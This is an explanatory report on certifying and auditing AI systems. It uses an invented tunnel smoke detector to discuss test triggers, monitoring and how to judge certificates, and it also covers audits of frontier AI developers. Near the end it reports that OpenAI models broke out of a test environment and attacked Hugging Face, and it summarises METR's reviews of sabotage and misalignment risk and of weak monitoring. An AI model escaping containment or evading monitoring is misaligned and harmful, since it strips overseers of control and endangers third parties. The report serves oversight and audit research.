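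AESIA also advises providers to test on hardware that exactly matches the final system in memory, speed and numerical precision, or, where that is impossible, to set separate robustness conditions for each environment. Shin and Pazienza's measurements support this advice. After each retraining, relevant modification or change in operating conditions, the provider should update the documentation with new test results. AESIA's section on certifying robustness is weaker because it mostly lists training methods and includes software licences, which don't test anything.

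A certificate for a detector that learned every day would have to cover the update process, with a test before each release. Most of these tests would have to be small, because the supplier couldn't collect 2,995 new incidents every day. For a system that detects rare emergencies, a few thoroughly tested updates a year are more realistic.

### Expiry dates, triggers and monitoring

There are three ways to keep a certificate up to date. A fixed validity period is easy to plan and enforce, but the certificate can be wrong for years before it expires. Retesting on defined triggers focuses effort on what has changed, but it works only if somebody notices and reports the change. Continuous monitoring can reveal changes that nobody reported. The three work best together, and TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme combines the first two, with a three-year certificate and a new certification after retraining.

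A trigger doesn't have to lead to a full test straight away. The laboratory can first run the old and new versions on the same stored images and look only at those where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 40 of 1,000 images of people. If each version finds 20 people that the other misses, there is no sign that the miss rate has changed. If the old version finds 30 and the new one only 10, the new version is probably worse, because chance alone would produce such an uneven split about once in 450 comparisons. Kaya used this kind of test for the chat models. This comparison can reveal a deterioration quickly, but it can't support a new claim of 1 miss in 1,000.

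Monitoring is difficult because someone has to know the right answers to calculate a miss rate. Operators see the detector's alarms and can reject the false ones, but they have no record of a person it missed unless someone else reports the incident. Because the right answers may arrive late or never, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, want auditors to estimate the risk that a system is breaking its limits.

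Even complete records would be of limited use for such rare failures. After the increase in smoke, the invented tunnel would have about 0.49 missed incidents a year instead of 0.18. It would still have no misses in about 61% of years, so a year without one is only weak evidence that the miss rate has not risen.

The authority can count smoke incidents much more easily than misses. If it investigates whenever there are ten or more misses in a year, it will investigate needlessly in less than 1% of ordinary years and detect an increase in the miss rate to 10% in over 99% of years. But the claim already fails when the miss rate is slightly above 5%. Lowering the threshold to five misses to catch smaller increases would trigger an investigation in more than a third of ordinary years. The supplier should therefore leave more room between the detector's normal miss rate and the limit.

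Another option is to estimate performance from the model's confidence. AESIA mentions this for cases where the right answers are unavailable. Suppose the detector gives a 1% probability of a person to each of 300 images that raised no alarm. If these probabilities are accurate, about three of the images contain someone. The method fails if the detector gives a near-zero probability when there is someone on a smoky road, which is the situation the authority fears most.

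Too many alerts are also a problem. If the platform checks 50 characteristics of the images every day and each check has a 5% chance of a false alert, operators will get two or three false alerts a day. Chauvin and colleagues, who checked hourly, reported a change only if it exceeded the recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. Leest and colleagues stress that some shifts are harmless and some failures cause no visible shift. If the tunnel images get darker, the cause may be winter, a dirty lens or a faulty camera update. Only the last two need a repair, and the brightness figures alone may not show which cause is responsible. Maintenance records and a list of recent updates would help operators identify it.

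Staged incidents avoid the problem of missing answers, because the testers know where the person is. A year of weekly tests without a miss would support only a limit of about 5.6% on the miss rate, which is too weak to confirm the claim. But the tests would quickly reveal an update that stopped the detector from finding anyone.

For the invented tunnel, the contract could contain these triggers:

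| Trigger | First check | Further action |
|---|---|---|
| New chip, driver, inference framework or compressed weights | Compare old and new versions on stored images | Full test if the new version finds fewer people |
| Retraining of the detector | Look for forgotten abilities on stored images | Full test on new incidents in any case |
| Change to the language model | Repeat the operators' questions | Return to the earlier version if the advice gets worse |
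| New lamps or cameras | Stage incidents in the new conditions | Full test before the authority relies on the detector again |
| Ten smoke incidents within a year | Recalculate the overall miss rate | Patrols or lower speeds until the system meets the limit |
| A missed person | Find out which layer failed | Full test after the repair |

The authority can notice the last three by itself, but it can't see the first three from the control room, so the contract must require the supplier to report them before they take effect. The supplier should also give the authority a list of the exact chips, software versions and settings that the laboratory tested, with a cryptographic hash of the weights. Comparing that list with the installed system would reveal many unreported changes, though not a change on another company's servers.

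## Judging a certificate and the body that issued it

Before the invented road authority signs a contract with such triggers, it has to decide how much the certificates in the supplier's bid are worth. A certificate may be a single page, but most of the useful details are in the documents behind it. Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University in Brno, told Zorz that for Common Criteria and FIPS 140 these documents usually run to as many as 100 pages. She thinks a procurement manager who doesn't know the scheme could need more than an hour just to find the basic facts.

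### What to check, in order

It saves time to start with the questions that can rule a certificate out.

1. **Product and version.** Compare both with the offer. If the version differs, the supplier has to show that the certification body extended the certificate to the new one.
2. **Evaluated configuration.** Look for the hardware, software and settings that the laboratory used. It may have switched off a function that the buyer needs.
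3. **Exclusions.** Find out what the assessors left out, including attacks and operating conditions.
4. **Requirements.** Get the text and find out who wrote it. A supplier can easily meet requirements that it chose itself.
5. **Tests and pass marks.** Look for the number of cases, the number of failures and the limit.
6. **Date.** Use the date of the tests, because the certification body may have issued the certificate many months later.
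7. **Current status.** Look the certificate up in the issuer's register, since a supplier can go on sending out a PDF after the issuer has withdrawn the certificate. Then search for vulnerabilities that people have reported since.
8. **Assessor.** Check with the accreditation body that the accreditation covers this kind of test. Ask who paid, what else the assessor sells to the supplier, and whether another assessor had already turned the product down.

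### Two invented certificates

Suppose two suppliers bid for the tunnel contract. The first sends this:

> **Certificate A** covers detector version 4.2 on server model T40, with inference framework 7.1 and the 40 cameras listed in the annex. The detector was tested in August 2026 against the road authority's specification of March 2026, which requires an alarm within ten seconds. In clear air, it missed none of 2,995 independent staged incidents, which puts the miss rate at no more than 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. In smoke with at least 30 metres' visibility, it missed none of 149, which puts the miss rate at no more than 1 in 50 with the same confidence. Version 4.1 had failed the smoke test in May. The certificate does not cover the assistant, thicker smoke or deliberate attacks. It is valid until August 2029 or until a listed component changes.

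The second sends this:

> **Certificate B.** This AI tunnel safety platform is robust, secure and trustworthy. It meets all the requirements of our Gold Level. This certificate is valid until 2029.

| Check | Certificate A | Certificate B |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Detector 4.2 | A "platform" with no version |
| Configuration | Server, framework and cameras | Missing |
| Exclusions | Assistant, thicker smoke, attacks | Missing |
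| Requirements | The buyer's own specification | "Gold Level", without the text |
| Tests and pass marks | Incidents, misses and limits | Missing |
| Date | Tests in August 2026 | Only the year of expiry |
| Current status | To look up | To look up, if the issuer keeps a register |
| Assessor | To check | To check |

Even with Certificate A, the authority needs the test report to find out whether any of the people in the staged incidents were lying down, and it needs separate evidence about attacks. A committee that skims both documents might even prefer Certificate B because it lists no problems, while A lists three gaps and a failed test.

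The second supplier may still have the better detector. The authority should ask for the test report and, if the supplier refuses, treat the bid as if it had no certificate.

### Vulnerabilities in certified products

Bakhtina also told Zorz that about six in ten vulnerabilities matched to certified products other than smartcards became public after the certification date, citing an analysis by the same university. For *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the records of 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, 1,631 active and 3,725 archived.

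Their software searched the US National Vulnerability Database for each product. It required the same vendor, a matching version number and a sufficiently similar product name, then assigned every vulnerability listed for the matching entry to the product. The researchers checked the results for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct. The software matched 684 certificates to an entry, and 362 had at least one vulnerability. The researchers left smartcards out of most of the analysis because that industry rarely reports its vulnerabilities to the database.

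In the rest, 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification and 41% before it. The later ones don't show that the laboratories did poor work, since people keep finding flaws for as long as a product is in use. The earlier ones look worse, because the laboratories could have known about them. Some of these may be false alarms, since the matching software would link a certified version 5.1.2 to an entry for version 5.1 even if the vendor had released 5.1.2 to fix the problem. Others were real. For example, one vendor didn't fix three vulnerabilities until three years after certification, although they were public before the certificate was issued.

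These numbers are hard to turn into a failure rate for certified products. The 362 certificates are 7% of the total, which may be too low because the software found no entry for most products. They are 53% of the matched ones, which is probably too high because a product often gets an entry only once someone reports a flaw in it. The researchers also didn't compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, so the study can't show whether certification makes products safer.

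Janovsky and colleagues found that products with higher assurance levels had less severe vulnerabilities on average (a rank correlation of −0.28) but not noticeably fewer (−0.02). They call correlations of around −0.28 strong, which seems generous, since a correlation of that size accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the severity ranking. The requirements for controlling product versions had a slightly stronger link with severity (−0.35). Products certified at higher levels may also be of a different kind, so the assurance level itself may not explain the lower severity.

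A product can have an active certificate even though someone has found a flaw in it. Of the active certificates, 88 had at least one matched vulnerability. Several vendors argued in updates to their certificates that a vulnerability was outside the certified scope, and gave their reasons in a report that the public can't read.

The flaw may be in a part the buyer has never heard of. In 2017 researchers found a weakness, ROCA, in a cryptographic library from the chipmaker Infineon. In June an Austrian company sent EU governments a warning that named two affected card products. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same library, and its government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before local elections with online voting. Janovsky and colleagues later linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16. The tunnel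 authority should therefore ask for a list of the libraries inside each component, and search for those libraries as well as the product name.

### Website seals and adverse selection

A certificate is evidence that a product is good only if good products are more likely to have it than poor ones. Suppose four in five tunnel detectors are good enough, and 60% of the good ones have a certificate. If only 10% of the poor ones have it, a certified detector has a 96% chance of being good. If 90% of the poor ones have it, because their suppliers need it more and the certifier is lax, the chance falls to 73%, and the authority would do better to choose a detector without the certificate.

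Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found this pattern among about half a million popular websites, some of which displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed programs the sites offered and checked them for spyware.

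Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads. The seal also seems to have got worse with time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. Edelman judged both groups by their later behaviour.

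A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with three untrustworthy sites out of 287. Edelman notes that industry sources attribute this to closer checks on applicants, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. This explanation is plausible, but three sites are too few to confirm it. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, though not statistically significant. The stricter process was also slow, and the seal later closed to new applicants.

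TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both figures suggest the process had some effect, but neither shows that certified sites ended up better than others. A better defence is that TRUSTe's rules didn't forbid adware or large amounts of email, so a site could meet them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Visitors who took the seal as a general sign of honesty would still have been misled. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is another reason to treat the study with some caution.

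### Certificates on weak or allegedly fabricated evidence

TRUSTe also kept certifying Gratis Internet, which offered free gifts online, after investigating complaints about it in 2004 and finding nothing wrong. Litigation by New York's attorney general later revealed that the company had sold the personal data of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy. Edelman adds that TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints about its members from January 2003 onwards and did not require a change in response to any of them.

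*Delve*, an anonymous account published under the name deepdelver, accuses the American start-up Delve of giving customers invented records of board meetings and tests, and of writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that simply signed them. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the accusations concern ISO 27001 and SOC 2 (an American type of audit report on security controls) and could affect hundreds of companies. Delve denies the accusations, saying that independent auditors are responsible for the reports and that its allegedly pre-filled evidence consisted of ordinary templates.

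These allegations are unproven, but they matter to a buyer because IANS Research warns that companies that relied on a flawed certificate may themselves be liable. If the tunnel supplier's certificate is based on such a report, the authority could call the auditor and ask which records they sampled and whom they interviewed.

### Why an assessor may be too lenient

In most schemes, the company being assessed pays the assessor. As Edelman points out, TRUSTe earned a fee for every seal it issued and nothing for a refusal, and strict standards would have discouraged renewals. A certifier has a reputation to protect, but customers may take years to notice that its standards have fallen.

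Competition between schemes can make this worse. A supplier can apply to several certifiers and show the buyer only the certificate it gets, much as it could repeat a test until a poor detector passed by luck. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving to a company they have audited. It calls for research into other ways of paying auditors, which would address the cause more directly.

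Secrecy makes leniency harder to detect. Janovsky and colleagues note that Common Criteria laboratories keep their test steps, tools and results confidential, so nobody else can repeat the work. Sometimes even the criteria are secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (September 2026) asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the US government reviews the most capable AI models. Some details, such as the exact prompts in an attack test, are kept secret for good reasons. Hiding the pass mark is much harder to justify, because a company's customers then cannot tell what the company had to achieve to pass.

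### Britain's plan for better assessors

Good assessors are also scarce. In September 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a plan to improve the supply, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. The roadmap counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, but independent assessors were a fairly small part of that market. According to the accountants' institute ICAEW, they struggled to find skilled staff, get information from the companies they assessed and keep up with the technology. The law firm Burges Salmon adds that the national accreditation body, UKAS, had not accredited the existing certifications for AI assurance.

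The government considered three remedies and chose to build a profession rather than certify assessors' processes or accredit the firms. Tech Monitor reports that the government thought process certification too complex, slow and expensive for now, and accreditation not yet viable. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes the roadmap, in which the government judged the market too young to "develop generalisable requirements to certify organisations".

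A group of professional bodies, companies and standards organisations was to start with a code of ethics and a skills framework. BCS, the professional body for computing, expected both within the group's first year. Professional certification would come later. The roadmap also promised better access to information and a fund for new assessment methods.

By June 2026, several bodies shared the work on AI assurance. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the trade association techUK, explains that BCS leads work on the profession, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute work on measurement. techUK leads a group that advises on behalf of industry. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that covers only a company's management system.

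Training and a code of ethics could make individual assessors more competent and more willing to refuse a certificate, but neither changes who pays the assessors. DSIT's web page now labels the roadmap as a publication of the former Starmer government, so the roadmap's remaining steps depend on the next government.

### Is certification worth the money?

The best argument for certification is that buyers can share the work. If 20 road authorities bought the same detector and each tested it to the limit of 1 in 1,000, they would have to stage 59,900 incidents in total. One trusted laboratory would need only 2,995, and each authority could add a short trial in its own tunnel. A laboratory can also examine source code and training data that no supplier would show to 20 customers. Judging by the TRUSTe figures, even a lax process can make applicants correct some faults.

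But a Common Criteria certificate takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Janovsky and colleagues. A small supplier with a better detector may not be able to afford one. A certificate for a fixed version also gives the supplier a reason to put off a security update, because the updated product may need another assessment.

Another danger is that buyers do nothing further once they have the certificate. Das Informatik-Magazin's *Trial, Error, Trust* (2026) discusses an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The British government responded by recommending, among other things, its Cyber Essentials certification for basic security. According to the article, this advice is right but no longer enough, because decades of hurried programming have left countless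 flaws that AI can now find in large numbers. That is a good reason to add monitoring and quick repairs to certification, though it hardly justifies skipping basic checks.

If 20 tunnel authorities can agree on the same smoke densities and alarm times, a shared certificate is much cheaper than separate tests. But an authority whose tunnel has unusual cameras or bends may learn more by spending the money on its own staged incidents.

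### Developers of the most capable models

Product certificates work less well for the companies that build the most capable AI models. These models have no single use for which a certifier could set a miss rate, and the companies change them often. The companies also use the models internally before release, when a product certificate would not apply. Outside audits of the whole company are therefore starting to cover what product certificates do not.

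Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence such an audit can give:

| Level | What it means | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them | Starting point for all developers of frontier models |
| AAL-2 | More access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
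| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less on trust | Research and trials; not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out any deception by the company that would affect the result in a significant way | Research and trials; not yet feasible |

Like the levels in Common Criteria, AAL levels describe how deeply auditors examined something, not how safe it is, so a company's AAL-2 audit could have alarming results.

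The proposal includes an expiry rule that many certificates lack. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically if an assumption stopped being true. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Several people in the group work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and UL Solutions, and could gain from a larger market for audits. These ties don't make the proposal wrong, but the group wants auditors to disclose ties of this kind.

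For example, the non-profit organisation METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version, and METR promised a new review if the public version changed in ways that affected its opinion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A certifier could easily add such a statement to a confidential test report, so that the road authority would know whether the hidden pages matter.

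In October 2026, METR reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Someone who read only the verdict would miss that the main reason for it may not hold for a more capable model.

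In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in a voluntary accord with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. The companies choose the auditors and presumably pay them. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

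The EU has taken a different approach, in which the regulator picks the assessors. Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, reports that the European Commission's AI Office has set up a consortium of two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and the French testing laboratory LNE. The consortium will study how advanced models could help attackers, develop tests, and assess models when the AI Office asks. The programme could lead to compulsory audits before the most capable models go into use in the EU. Because the AI Office picks the assessors, developers can't choose a lenient one, but the office should still ask what other business the consulting firms do with the developers.
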